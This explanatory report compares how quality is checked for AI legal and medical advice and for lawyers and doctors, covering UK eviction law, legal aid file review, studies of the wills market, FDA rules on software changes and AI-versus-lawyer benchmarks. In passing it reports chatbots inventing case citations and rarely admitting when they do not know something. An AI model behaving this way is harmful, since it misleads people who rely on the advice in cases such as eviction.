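# Quality assurance for AI legal and medical advice: who checks it, who answers for it, and when the public may overrule the professions

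## What would it mean for AI to do legal work better than a lawyer?

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now give legal and medical advice to anyone who types in a question. According to *Can you trust AI*, an investigation by the British consumer organisation Which?, just over one in ten always or often rely on AI for legal advice, and one in five for medical matters. The law's checks on such advice were designed for human advisers: lawyers and doctors must qualify before they practise, their professions can discipline them, and clients or patients can sue them. Quality assurance for AI advice needs equivalent ways to establish how good a model's advice is, update that assessment as models change, and decide who pays when the advice is wrong. Some tests now report that models match or beat lawyers at certain tasks. What these results show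 depends on what the testers measured and whom they compared the models with.

### A tenant and an eviction notice

Suppose a private tenant in England asks a chatbot in early August 2026 whether her "section 21" notice, dated 20 April, is valid. She has heard nothing since she got it. A section 21 notice let a landlord end an assured shorthold tenancy, the usual form of private letting, without proving that the tenant was at fault. Shelter's *How section 21 notices will be abolished* (2026) explains that the landlord had to use the correct form, protect the tenant's deposit and serve the right documents, such as a gas safety certificate. The Renters' Rights Act abolished these notices for private tenancies from 1 May 2026. An older notice stayed usable only if the landlord started court proceedings within six months of serving it or by 31 July 2026, whichever came first. The UK government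 puts the change off until 2027 for tenants of registered social housing providers, such as housing associations.

The chatbot therefore has to ask who the landlord is, what happened to the deposit and whether any papers have gone to court to answer properly. Even with those answers, it could get the deadline wrong. Norwich City Council's *Landlords must act by 31 July on possession notices served before May* (2026) told landlords that the court must have issued the claim by the deadline. Shelter, quoting the Act, says the landlord must have "requested the court to issue the claim form", so lodging the papers in time may be enough. If this landlord's papers reached the court on 30 July and the court issued the claim on 5 August, the two versions lead to opposite answers. A chatbot that repeated the council's page would tell the tenant she was safe when she might be weeks from a possession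 order.

### Four measures of quality

Most people would first check whether the answer gets the law right, which means stating the rules in force that day and applying them to this tenant's facts. For example, "Your landlord can serve a section 21 notice" was correct for most private tenants on 30 April 2026 but wrong from 1 May.

But a correct answer alone will not keep her in her home. Shelter says landlords can use an accelerated procedure in which the court may order possession without a hearing if nobody disputes the facts. If the tenant files a defence, there is a hearing. So she needs a complete document that raises the right points and reaches the court on time. Whether a document is complete and usable is a separate measure from whether the answer is correct. Ross (2026), writing for an Australian tenants' organisation in *AI & tenancy advice*, notes that AI tools produce professional,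 confident-sounding documents, which people often struggle to write themselves. This fluency is helpful, but it is also a hazard because a well-written document can still get the law wrong.

Then there is the client's result, which is what she actually cares about: whether she stays, for how long, and at what cost.

The last measure is conduct, which covers confidentiality, loyalty and candour. If the tenant told a solicitor that she had sublet a room, the law would protect the conversation. According to a University of Sussex article on renters and AI, anything shared with ChatGPT lacks that protection and could in theory end up as evidence in court. Loyalty is also a problem, since the same chatbot may be advising her landlord, whereas conflict-of-interest rules would stop a solicitor from acting for both sides of the dispute. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable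 answers about public services* (2026) offers some evidence on candour. It describes a study in which the Open Data Institute, a British research body, compared chatbots' answers with official government sources. Many answers were correct, but the chatbots attempted every question and rarely indicated that they did not know something, a fault that a count of correct answers would miss. The models in that study were small or ageing, so the finding may not apply to the strongest systems on sale today.

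Testers usually assess only the AI's answers. Business Companion (2025), a guidance site for traders, reports that Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools and had its experts rate the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. These criteria are broader than most, but they don't cover what happened to a person who followed the advice.

Even if results are the measure that matters most, a single result is a poor guide to the quality of the advice behind it. Tangermann's *Woman Wins Court Case by Using ChatGPT as a Lawyer* describes Lynn White, a Californian tenant who had fallen behind on rent and lost a jury trial. She stopped working with a local tenant advocacy network, represented herself with the help of ChatGPT and the AI search tool Perplexity, and overturned her eviction notice. The advice may well have been excellent, but her victory does not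 establish that, because people also win when the other side blunders. In a Los Angeles case described in eDiscovery Today's *Leading Eviction Law Firm Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2023), the judge threw out an eviction suit after the landlord's law firm had cited cases that did not exist. The tenant stayed in their home, but that outcome is almost no evidence of how good the tenant's own lawyer was. Stories like White's are also a skewed sample, since a tenant who follows a chatbot's advice and loses seldom makes the news.

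A client can also lose after getting good advice. Under the rules that replaced section 21, a landlord can claim possession for rent arrears. The UK government's *Guide to the Renters' Rights Act* (2025) says that on the mandatory ground the tenant must owe at least three months' rent both when the landlord serves notice and at the hearing. A competent adviser would tell the tenant to reduce the debt below three months' rent before the hearing, which would defeat the mandatory ground. The landlord could still rely on a discretionary ground that covers any arrears, under which the judge decides whether eviction is reasonable. Judges can differ about that, so a tenant who took the best advice available might still lose her home.

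Losing a case does not always show that bad legal work caused the loss. The Colorado Bar Association's *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone, LLC* summarises an appeal in which a tenant without a lawyer filed an AI-drafted brief containing invented cases. The court declined to sanction him and affirmed the judgment against him. The brief was plainly bad, but it is unclear whether a sound one would have won the appeal. Doctors face the same difficulty, since some patients recover after a wrong diagnosis and others die after a right one. We can learn very little from one case, but across several hundred comparable tenants, luck and careless opponents would roughly even out and the results would become informative.

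### Better than whom?

"Better" also depends on what the AI is compared with. An average lawyer is the natural comparison for a client who would otherwise hire whoever is nearby. Comparing the AI with the best lawyer is more useful for finding out whether human skill still adds anything on a given task. A law firm or advice charity should probably care most about the comparison with a lawyer using AI, because it could adopt that arrangement (Citizens Advice already has a tool, Caddy, that helps its advisers find answers). A model could do better than lawyers working alone but worse than lawyers using the same model. The AI can also be compared with having no legal help at all.

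That last comparator is the realistic one for a large part of the public. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, surveyed more than 17,000 people in 2023 and found that 32% of those with a legal need had it unmet, most often because they did not get professional help. The Board's *Two in three people have legal problems* gives nearly the same figure, 31%, for 2019.

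The 32% headline figure seems to understate unmet legal need because it includes many people who needed no help in its base. The Legal Services Board's *Online survey of individuals’ handling of legal issues in England and Wales* describes it as a share of adults with a contentious issue (broadly, a dispute) that had concluded. *Find out what your clients need*, from the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body that ran the survey jointly with the Board, reports that 51% had a legal need, comprising 19% whose need was met and 32% whose need was not. Those figures only add up if they are all percentages of everyone with a concluded dispute. Roughly 63% of the people who needed help therefore had an unmet need.

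"Unmet" need, however, includes more than a lack of professional help. The Legal Services Board and the Law Society's *Legal needs of Individuals in England and Wales* (2022), the technical report on the 2019 wave, counts a need as unmet if the person had no professional support, if the matter took more than two years, or if the person would have liked more assistance. It describes this method as experimental. A client with a good but slow solicitor can therefore count as having an unmet need. The most relevant figure for AI is the 20% who got no professional help, or about two in five of those in need. Their alternative to a chatbot was a search engine, a relative or nothing. The proportion without professional help varies a lot by subject. In 2019, 73% of people who needed help with a consumer problem had no professional adviser, while 70% of those who needed help with a family matter did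 get help. Asking whether AI is better than nothing is therefore a fairer test for a dispute over a faulty washing machine than for a divorce.

Being better than no help is a low standard, but a chatbot can fail to meet it. A tenant who moves out because a chatbot told her an invalid eviction notice was valid would have been better off asking nobody. The standard is also unsuitable for users who have other help available, such as Lynn White, who had a tenant advocacy network to turn to but left it.

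### Licensed professions and reserved work

Lawyers belong to a licensed profession, whose members must prove their competence before they may practise and can lose the right to practise if they misbehave. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, an article in the *McGill Law Journal*, describes the legal framework around that licence. Professionals owe their clients a duty of loyalty, which means acting in the client's interests, and a duty of care, which means acting competently and diligently. They are also liable for bad advice. The article finds that much of this framework could extend to AI, but discipline is harder to apply, because the threat of losing a licence that may make a careless solicitor more careful is unlikely to change how a machine-learning system behaves.

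The state can protect a profession's title, its work, or both. In England and Wales the title "lawyer" is not protected, as the Legal Services Consumer Panel, a statutory body that speaks for clients, pointed out to Parliament's Justice Committee. Instead, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities to authorised people: appearing for a client in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain documents for the transfer of land, applying for probate, notarial work and administering oaths. Anyone may sell most other legal services, including wills and help with an online divorce, though immigration advice has its own regulator. Doing reserved work without authorisation, known as unauthorised practice, is a crime in England. American states generally reserve much more, so that advising a particular person on her legal problem usually counts as practising law. A person without a licence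 may tell our tenant in London that her notice is invalid, but giving the same advice could be unlawful in many American states. In medicine the most familiar reserved task is prescribing, since patients can get many drugs only through a licensed prescriber.

The usual argument for reserving legal work to lawyers is that clients cannot easily judge its quality, because they lack the knowledge they are seeking help for. In the 2019 survey, only 16% of people with a contentious legal issue even described it as "legal". The Consumer Panel notes that clients may also not discover a defect in a will or similar document for some time. Clients do complain about problems they can see. In the 2019 survey, their reasons for dissatisfaction included higher bills than expected, delay and advisers who failed to keep them informed, though 37% of dissatisfied clients did nothing about it.

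Licensing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. According to the Panel, most clients wrongly believe that every legal adviser is regulated, and there is no single register where they can check. Clients of unregulated advisers cannot complain to the Legal Ombudsman. Even a regulated adviser may be mediocre or impossible to reach. Solicitors Journal's *Unregulated legal services pose challenges* (2026) quotes Jelena Lentzos, a director at the Legal Services Board, questioning the assumption "that regulated always means good and unregulated always means risky".

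### Two kinds of override

When a model and a professional disagree, somebody has to decide which to follow. Professional override is a lawyer's or doctor's rejection of a model's output in a particular case. For example, a solicitor reads a chatbot's advice that a tenant's notice has lapsed, learns that the landlord's papers reached the court on 30 July, and tells the tenant to prepare a defence. The solicitor may be right or wrong, but the decision binds nobody else, and the solicitor may accept the model's answer for the next client.

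Democratic override means that an elected body, or one answerable to it, makes a rule that displaces a profession's judgement on who may advise, what standard applies or whose answer stands. Ordinary law-making does not count. When Parliament abolished section 21, for example, it changed the right answer for solicitors and chatbots alike, but not who may give it.

An elected body can change who may advise, for example by taking an activity off the reserved list or by licensing an AI system to carry it out. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* suggests licensing the system itself in advance where AI advises without supervision. An elected body can also change the standard that advice must meet. For instance, it could have a public body set a permitted rate of serious errors (mistakes that could cause the client to lose money, rights, liberty or health) in a field where courts have looked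 to professional practice.

Deciding whose answer prevails intervenes more directly in individual cases. A legislature might require a public legal-advice service to act on an approved model's assessment of an eviction notice even when the service's own solicitor disagrees. The solicitor could still record her objection, but she could no longer stop the service from acting on the model's answer. The judge would still decide whether the notice was valid.

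## How do law and medicine check the quality of professional work today?

Most checks on lawyers happen before they have any clients or after a client has complained. Hardly anyone outside a law firm reads a sample of its ordinary cases. The usual checks therefore don't show how often lawyers get things wrong, which makes it difficult to say whether an AI model is better than a lawyer. A file-review scheme for publicly funded work in England and Wales gives some idea of how often lawyers make mistakes, as do two studies from the same jurisdiction. Doctors know more about their results, at least where patients die or need a second operation. Medicine also has a procedure for approving software and later changes to it.

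### From the qualifying exam to the courtroom

Suppose our tenant had taken her section 21 notice to a solicitor, who read the council's page and told her that the notice had lapsed because the court issued the claim after 31 July. This advice is wrong on Shelter's reading of the Act. Several checks might have prevented or caught the mistake.

The earliest check is on entry to the profession. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, admits people who pass a two-stage exam, complete two years of work experience and satisfy it that they are of good character. The exam combines multiple-choice questions on the law with simulated tasks, such as interviewing a client and drafting a document. For many solicitors this will be the closest outside check on their ability, but it happens only once and cannot test whether they know about later changes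 in the law, such as a new deadline set by Parliament. Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson (2003), in *Contesting Professionalism*, also noted that many law students get no training in welfare benefits, debt or housing law, yet the same licence lets them advise on all three.

After that, lawyers face a lighter, periodic check. The SRA used to require 16 hours of training a year. It now asks solicitors to work out what they need to learn and declare each year that they have done so. Most American states still require a set number of hours. Regulators therefore find out that a lawyer attended a course or signed a declaration, but not whether she knows the new possession rules.

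Supervision is the only routine check that can stop bad advice before it reaches the client. A partner may read a junior's letter and spot the error, but a partner who had read the same council page would have let our solicitor's letter through. The firm also mostly decides whose work to review and how closely, and nobody outside sees the result. In 2011 interviews for IFF Research's *Understanding the consumer experience of will-writing services*, 97 solicitors' firms and will-writing companies described how they dealt with the difficulties of writing wills. Only 10% mentioned reviewing drafts internally, though others may have done it without saying so.

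Complaints and disciplinary processes begin when someone reports a problem. The Legal Ombudsman deals with poor service and can order a firm to pay compensation. The SRA deals with misconduct and can take serious cases to a tribunal, which can strike a solicitor off. A client may also sue for negligence. These processes can examine a single case in depth, but they seldom reach cases where the client never realised anything was wrong. Our tenant might blame her landlord or the court for the possession order and never suspect her solicitor. In the research by Moorhead and colleagues, 75% of clients who complained to a solicitors' firm were dissatisfied with how it handled the complaint.

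Finally, if there is a dispute, the other side has a strong reason to look for mistakes. The landlord's lawyer would point out that the papers reached the court in time, and the judge would probably agree. By then it may be too late for the tenant to prepare a proper defence. The ruling, like any single result, is also a poor guide to the quality of either lawyer's work. If one party does not respond, the judge sees only the other's papers. Most legal work never leads to a dispute. Nobody opposes a will while the person who made it is alive, and a badly drafted contract may cause no trouble for years.

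### File review in legal aid

The main exception is legal aid, which is public funding for people who could not otherwise afford a lawyer. The Legal Aid Agency pays independent practitioners to read closed case files from the firms and advice organisations it funds. This is file review, although the agency calls it peer review. The agency's *Independent Peer Review Process Document* (2026) reports more than 6,600 reviews in England and Wales since 2005, or roughly 300 a year. The reviews cover crime, family, housing, immigration and asylum, and mental health.

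A randomisation tool picks 15 files from the cases the firm has recently closed, normally within the past year, so the firm has no say in what the reviewer reads. The reviewer works down the list until she has assessed 12, and the other three are spares in case a file is unsuitable. She does not know why the Legal Aid Agency chose the firm, and she normally works in a different region. Reviewers must also do good work themselves, and the agency says that all current reviewers hold one of the top two grades for their own work.

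In each file, the reviewer looks at what the lawyer found out from the client and other sources, what advice he gave based on it, and what he then did. She grades each file from 1 to 5, then grades the firm overall on the same scale. She doesn't average the file grades, because good work for one client doesn't necessarily make up for poor work for another. The whole review takes up to 14 hours.

| Grade | What the work looks like | What follows |
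|---|---|---|
| 1. Excellence | Full and correct advice fitted to each client, with skilful tactics | The grade normally stands for three years |
| 2. Competence Plus | Full and correct advice, with a proactive approach | The grade normally stands for three years |
| 3. Threshold Competence | Adequate advice, though sometimes limited | The firm meets its contract but receives a list of improvements to make |
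| 4. Below Competence | Inadequate advice, and some cases handled without reasonable skill and care | Breach of contract, possible sanctions, and usually a second review after six months |
| 5. Failure in Performance | Work far below the standard, with at least one major or complete failure | Breach of contract, possible sanctions up to losing the contract, and usually a second review within six months |

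A firm has 28 days to dispute a 4 or a 5. If the grade stands, the firm must also pay for the review. A different reviewer then carries out a second review, usually on files that the firm opened and closed after the first grade became final, so the firm cannot fail twice for the same mistakes. Another 4 or 5 is a fundamental breach of the contract. The agency has also committed to publishing confirmed grades, which clients can't get for most other lawyers.

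To guard against erratic marking, an independent expert compares each reviewer's grades with those of the rest of the panel, and a senior reviewer or the expert rechecks a fifth of all reports that award a 3. The Legal Aid Agency also cites research by government statisticians, who found that reviewing 12 files gives at least 97.5% confidence that the grade reflects the firm's overall quality.

That may be true of the grade, but 12 files are too few to measure rare mistakes. If a firm makes a serious error in one case in 20, there is about a 54% chance (0.95^12) that a random sample of 12 cases will contain no serious errors. File review is good at telling a careless firm from a careful one, but it cannot show that a careful firm's error rate is 1% rather than 5%, which is the sort of figure people often want for an AI system.

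Timing is another limit. Firms face a review every three to five years, apart from cases the agency prioritises. Legal Action Group's *Pat on the back or slap in the face* tells advisers that most reviews are random and that most practices reach a 3, although some need a second try. Our tenant's file would probably never be reviewed. If it were, a reviewer who specialised in housing could well notice the wrong deadline, but the case would already be over. Other clients might benefit, because the agency recommends that firms check all their open cases as soon as they receive a report. A reviewer also sees only the file, so she may miss something the client would have mentioned if the solicitor had asked.

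Scotland runs a similar scheme with some differences. The Law Society of Scotland's *Peer Review Manual* explains that every firm registered for civil legal aid is subject to review. Reviewers give one of three marks (below, meets or exceeds requirements) and, according to the Society's *C3*, apply the standard of reasonable competence expected of a solicitor of ordinary skills. The scheme also concentrates on the individual practitioner. *The Peer Review Process*, a guide to such schemes, points out that a review of a whole firm may not cover everyone's work.

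Neither scheme covers private clients. Somebody who pays a solicitor for a divorce or a house purchase benefits from the entry exam and the complaints system, but no outsider routinely checks a sample of that solicitor's files.

### Lawyers against non-lawyers

The criteria for civil file review developed from research on a pilot of legal aid contracts between 1997 and 1999. The pilot included advice agencies as well as solicitors, so Moorhead and colleagues could test whether lawyers do better work than people without the licence. They studied 143 organisations, of which 100 employed lawyers and 43 were not-for-profit agencies staffed almost entirely by non-lawyers. These organisations advised on matters such as welfare benefits, debt, housing and employment, and their work included tribunal cases but no court litigation.

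Seven solicitors, chosen from 170 applicants, marked closed files on a five-point scale. The results for 718 files were as follows.

| Grade | Non-lawyers' files | Solicitors' files |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 13% | 3% |
| Competence plus | 28% | 21% |
| Threshold competence | 34% | 52% |
| Inadequate | 24% | 21% |
| Poor | 1% | 4% |

In both groups, 25% of the files fell below the threshold, but 41% of the non-lawyers' files were better than merely competent, compared with 24% of the solicitors'. After the researchers adjusted for the type of case, the time spent on it and the marker, solicitors' files also appeared much more likely to fall below the threshold. This second finding is less secure because it does not show up in the raw figures, and because the researchers also adjusted for whether the client got any money, which partly depends on how good the work was.

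Clients of the non-lawyers also generally got better results. Across 82,705 closed cases, non-lawyers obtained a lump sum for 13% of clients and solicitors for 3%. For new or higher regular payments, such as benefits, the figures were 12% and 2%. Some of this gap arose because the two groups took on different work, but after adjustment, solicitors in benefits cases were still only about a quarter as likely as non-lawyer agencies to win the client money. Results in housing cases were mixed. Clients were slightly happier with the non-lawyers, but after adjustment the difference was not quite statistically significant.

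This evidence is limited because the organisations had volunteered or taken part in earlier pilots, and nobody assigned clients to them at random. The markers could also tell whose files they were reading. They were all solicitors, so any bias might have favoured solicitors, but the researchers had deliberately picked people who had worked in both sectors. The non-lawyers also took at least two and a half hours longer over most comparable cases and cost about twice as much per case. Their contracts rewarded them for working more hours, whereas the solicitors had better-paid work to move on to.

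The researchers also sent actors and market researchers to pose as clients. These visits raised more concerns about the agencies than about the solicitors, although the difference was not statistically significant. At the agencies, new clients often met a volunteer first, and the volunteers tended to give poor advice. Five of the 12 visits to agencies met problems such as long queues or closed doors. File review could not have detected these access problems, because no one opens a file for a person who leaves without being seen.

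Moorhead and colleagues concluded that specialisation matters more than professional status. Two earlier studies they cite, of tribunals and other hearings, found much the same. A caseworker who handles benefits appeals every day will probably do them better than a solicitor who sees a few each year. The conclusion is plausible for the kinds of law in the study, but it is weak evidence about a complex company sale or a murder trial.

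Payment also affected quality. The pilot randomly allocated solicitors' firms to three payment schemes. Although all the firms were licensed, the worst work came from those whose contract rewarded volume by paying a fixed sum for a minimum number of cases. Because the allocation was random, this result is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the comparison between lawyers and non-lawyers.

### A hundred and one wills

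The other study looked at work that private clients had paid for. The Legal Services Board wanted to know whether it should regulate will-writing, which is unreserved work. Together with three other bodies, including the SRA, it commissioned IFF Research to assess the quality of wills. The shoppers were real consumers who needed a will, though the exercise is often called mystery shopping. IFF Research recruited them online, had them buy a will from a provider of their choice, and collected the finished document along with a detailed questionnaire about their family, property and wishes.

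A solicitor and a specialist will-writer then separately assessed whether each will was legally valid and whether it met the person's needs. If they disagreed, three more assessors joined and the majority decided. Of 101 wills, 26 failed.

| Who wrote the will | Wills assessed | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solicitor | 41 | 9 | 22% |
| Specialist will-writer | 24 | 5 | 21% |
| Bank or affiliate group, such as a union | 10 | 1 | 10% |
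| The consumer, using a pack or website | 26 | 11 | 42% |

Only eight wills failed on validity. Usually, the will did not do what the client needed, for instance because it left out part of the estate or ignored something that might happen later. Simple wills failed about as often as complex ones (12 of 49 and 14 of 52), so difficult circumstances do not explain the failures. Some failures would have done little harm, while others could have cost a beneficiary the whole inheritance.

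Clients seem to have noticed very little of this. In a separate survey of 500 people who had recently bought a will, 84% of those who had used a solicitor rated the will's quality at eight or more out of ten. Satisfaction scores are therefore a poor substitute for having an expert read the document.

Legal Futures' *LSB "putting too much weight" on solicitors' poor score* reports that the Law Society objected to the weight the Board put on these results, arguing that such a small sample was indicative rather than representative. The criticism is fair. With nine failures in 41, the true failure rate for solicitors could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 37%, and the range for will-writers is wider. The study found no sign of a large difference between the two groups, but it does not show that they are equally good. The Board still took the findings seriously and, according to its *LSB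 Announces First Statutory Investigation Into Will Writing* (2011), opened a formal investigation that July into how to protect people who buy wills, probate and estate administration.

Both studies are old and they used different standards, but in each, experienced practitioners found that between a fifth and a quarter of the ordinary professional work they examined fell short. An AI model's 15% failure rate on a test should be compared with figures like these rather than with perfection.

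### How medicine checks its doctors

Doctors go through a similar sequence of exams, supervised training, licensing and complaints. Medicine adds several checks on work that doctors have already done.

One of the oldest checks is the morbidity and mortality meeting, where the staff of a hospital department discuss patients who died or suffered complications. A bad outcome is enough to put a case on the agenda, even if nobody has complained. Staff can then ask whether a different decision would have helped. But they may go easy on a senior surgeon, and a poor decision is unlikely to come up if the patient recovered. Since September 2024, independent medical examiners in England and Wales have also looked at every death that a coroner does not investigate, but nobody carries out a comparable review when tenants lose their homes.

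Doctors in the UK also go through revalidation, which the General Medical Council introduced in 2012. Every doctor has a yearly appraisal and collects feedback from patients and colleagues. A senior doctor then recommends, normally every five years, whether the council should let the doctor keep their licence. Unlike the complaints system, revalidation covers doctors whom nobody has reported. Its weakness is that the doctor supplies much of the evidence. Revalidation does not generally require an outsider to check a random sample of the doctor's notes, the way the Legal Aid Agency checks lawyers' files, so a doctor who keeps missing the same diagnosis without realising it may still pass.

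Outcome registries come closer to measuring what patients care about. The National Joint Registry, which began in 2003, records hip and knee replacements in England and Wales and tracks which patients later need another operation. Its data helped expose the high failure rate of a metal-on-metal hip that DePuy recalled in 2010. Individual surgeons probably could not have spotted the pattern, since each saw only a few failures. Statisticians can also use such data to raise an alarm while a surgeon's results are getting worse.

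Accreditation checks the hospital as an organisation. In the United States, inspectors from bodies such as the Joint Commission visit every few years to look at things like infection control, staffing and drug storage. It is doubtful whether this saves lives. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared hospitals that private accreditors had approved with those that state agencies had inspected, and found no clear difference in death rates. Both groups had faced some kind of inspection, so the study doesn't show that inspection is useless, but private accreditation seems to have added little benefit over state inspection.

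### Why medicine can count its results, and where it can't

Death and repeat surgery are easy to define, and hospitals record them whether or not the surgeon wants them to. Each year, thousands of patients have nearly the same operation, so researchers can compare many similar cases and adjust for age and other illnesses. In the NHS, a single patient number lets them link an operation in Leeds to a death in Bristol two years later.

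Law has few of these advantages. There is no accepted scale for how strong a tenant's case was at the start. Many disputes end in confidential settlements, and lawyers' duty of confidentiality makes them reluctant to share files with researchers. One side's win in court is usually the other's loss, so better lawyers on both sides would not raise the overall success rate, whereas better surgeons would reduce deaths. Much legal work also has no measurable result. Even in the legal aid pilot, which recorded what happened to each client, Moorhead and colleagues noted that few cases ended in anything concrete, because many people had come only for advice.

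Courts already record which tenants kept their homes, and an agency could link those records to whoever advised each tenant. The wills study shows that assessors can judge a document against a client's needs without waiting for the outcome, which may be more realistic for most legal work.

The quality of medical work is harder to check outside the operating theatre. A family doctor who dismisses an early cancer may never hear of the diagnosis, because a hospital makes it a year later. Registries hold little information on whether a patient with depression received good care, or whether an operation was necessary. Publishing results can also distort treatment, because surgeons can improve their figures by turning away the patients who most need them. Dranove and colleagues (2003) found in *Is More Information Better?* that public report cards on heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania encouraged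 hospitals and surgeons to favour healthier patients.

Data also help only if someone acts on them. In 2001, the public inquiry into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary found that enough information had existed to raise serious questions about the death rate years before the operations stopped. Nobody was clearly responsible for following it up.

### Approving software that keeps changing

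Regulators also review some medical software before it can be sold. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease, unless Congress has exempted that kind of software. The FDA requires more evidence for riskier devices, and makers of the riskiest must show that their products are safe and effective. Most AI devices go through an easier process, 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For example, a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans might qualify by performing well on stored scans with known diagnoses. Makers often get this clearance without a trial of whether patients do better.

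The FDA clears a particular version of medical software for a particular use. If the maker then changes the software in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker normally has to apply again. This is awkward for AI developers, who like to retrain their models whenever they have better data. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve certain changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

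A plan has three parts. Suppose the maker of the stroke program expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner. The first part describes the planned change, in this case retraining the model on scans from the new machine. The second is a protocol that sets out where the new scans will come from, how the maker will keep the test scans separate from the training scans, what share of strokes the new version must detect, and a limit on false alarms. The third assesses the benefits and risks, such as the retrained model becoming worse at reading scans from older machines. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Afterwards the maker can release the new version without another application, but only if it passes the agreed tests. Extending the program to brain tumours would be a new use and would need a new application.

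This works well for changes the maker can foresee. It works much less well for a general language model, because a new version may behave differently on thousands of tasks at once. A company that builds a medical product on someone else's model may not even know what has changed.

After selling a device, the maker must still run a quality system, investigate complaints, and tell the FDA, usually within 30 days, about deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Since February 2026 the American rules on quality systems have largely followed the international standard for medical devices. But reporting depends on somebody noticing that the software was at fault, and a missed stroke can look like bad luck. No general rule requires makers of AI devices to publish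 a running error rate. In September 2025 the FDA was still asking the public how best to measure the performance of these devices in everyday use.

Much medical AI falls outside this system. A 2016 law exempts some software that gives doctors recommendations, as long as the doctors can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to be less strict about some tools that give a doctor a single recommendation.

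Software for patients does not qualify for that exemption, but general chatbots avoid FDA review because whether something is a device depends on the use its maker intends. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sell them as general assistants. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records, in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Somebody with chest pain may well ask it for a diagnosis anyway. As a result, a program that reads one kind of scan can face FDA review, while a chatbot that answers questions about every disease does not.

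Law has no real equivalent to this. No regulator in England and Wales or the United States generally tests legal software before it goes on sale or agrees in advance which updates are acceptable, and developers have no general duty to report serious errors. The nearest English example is Garfield AI, a firm that uses a language model to help people recover small debts. The SRA authorised it in 2025 after looking at how it would check the model's output and protect confidential information. The system may not suggest case law, where invented citations are a known danger. But the SRA was licensing a law firm, whose solicitors remain responsible for what the system produces. Utah has something closer to monitoring after sale. Since 2020 its Supreme Court has let approved providers try new kinds of legal service, including some that use software in place of lawyers, provided they report data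 on complaints and possible harm to clients.

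## Have AI models outperformed lawyers in tests?

AI tools have scored higher than lawyers at summarising documents, answering questions about them and researching American law, and law professors have preferred models' short answers to those of their colleagues. Lawyers have done better at marking up contracts and answering questions that depend on commercial context. Most of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark is harder and covers the models on sale in late 2026, but no lawyer's score on it has been published, so it doesn't show whether those models do its tasks better than lawyers.

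### Seven tasks for law firms

In February 2025, the *Vals Legal AI Report*, published by Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, compared four AI products sold to law firms with a group of lawyers. Eight law firms gave the company more than 500 questions of the kind their lawyers handle, along with model answers and the points a correct answer had to contain. An outsourcing company then found "average" independent lawyers and sent them the same questions as if they came from an ordinary client, so the lawyers did not know they were in a study. They had two weeks to answer and worked without generative AI.

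A language model, known as an LLM judge, marked the answers point by point. For most tasks, the score is the share of points the answer got right, called the criterion pass rate.

| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1% | 94.8% |
| Summarising documents | 50.3% | 77.2% |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% |
| Extracting information from documents | 71.1% | 75.1% |
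| Building a chronology | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Marking up changes to a contract (redlining) | 79.7% | 65.0% |
| Researching US company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% |

Vals AI reports that the tools beat the lawyers on four tasks, but only the first three results are reliable. On the fourth, extraction, the best tool led by four points, which chance could easily explain because each score has a margin of error of about three points either way. The average tool scored 70.4% on that task, slightly below the lawyers.

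The table also compares the best of several tools with an average lawyer, which favours the tools. Companies could withdraw a product from any task before publication, so poor results could be left out for the tools but not for the lawyers. Harvey, whose product came top on most tasks, withdrew from the research on company filings, and LexisNexis withdrew from everything in the report.

The lawyers also tended to give the shortest adequate answer, partly because nobody had told them who would read it or why. A marking scheme that gives credit for each point rewards longer answers, and Vals AI noticed that longer answers did score higher on some tasks. This may partly explain the lawyers' 50.3% for summaries, which are meant to leave things out. *Debunking the Myth* (2025), by the legal-services company Elevate, complains that almost all commentators took the report to mean that AI was now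 better than lawyers.

The lawyers had an advantage of their own when researching company filings. They could use Google and the regulator's search page, whereas the one AI product that remained in this test may not have had access to every type of filing. AI systems have since become much better at searching on their own, so this result is probably out of date.

### Two hundred research questions

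Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of legal research, published in October 2025, had a better design. Law firms wrote 200 questions about American federal and state law. Three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered them, and so did lawyers who did research for clients at an American firm. The lawyers could use any resource except generative AI. This time people marked the answers, with at least two lawyers or law librarians assessing each one without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy counted for half the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

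Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research study finds* (2025) reports that the AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall on legal research, while the lawyers scored 69%.

| | Specialist AI | ChatGPT | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 71% |
| Sources | 76% | 70% | 68% |
| Presentation | 70% | 67% | 60% |

ChatGPT was therefore as accurate as the products built for lawyers, which did better mainly on their sources.

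Lawyers were still ahead in four of the ten types of question. According to Vals AI, they did better where the answer required understanding context, comparing several jurisdictions or judging how to combine sources. One question asked whether California lets a buyer cancel a deal if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers realised that it concerned financial securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, because some answered as if it were about real estate and others missed the right provision.

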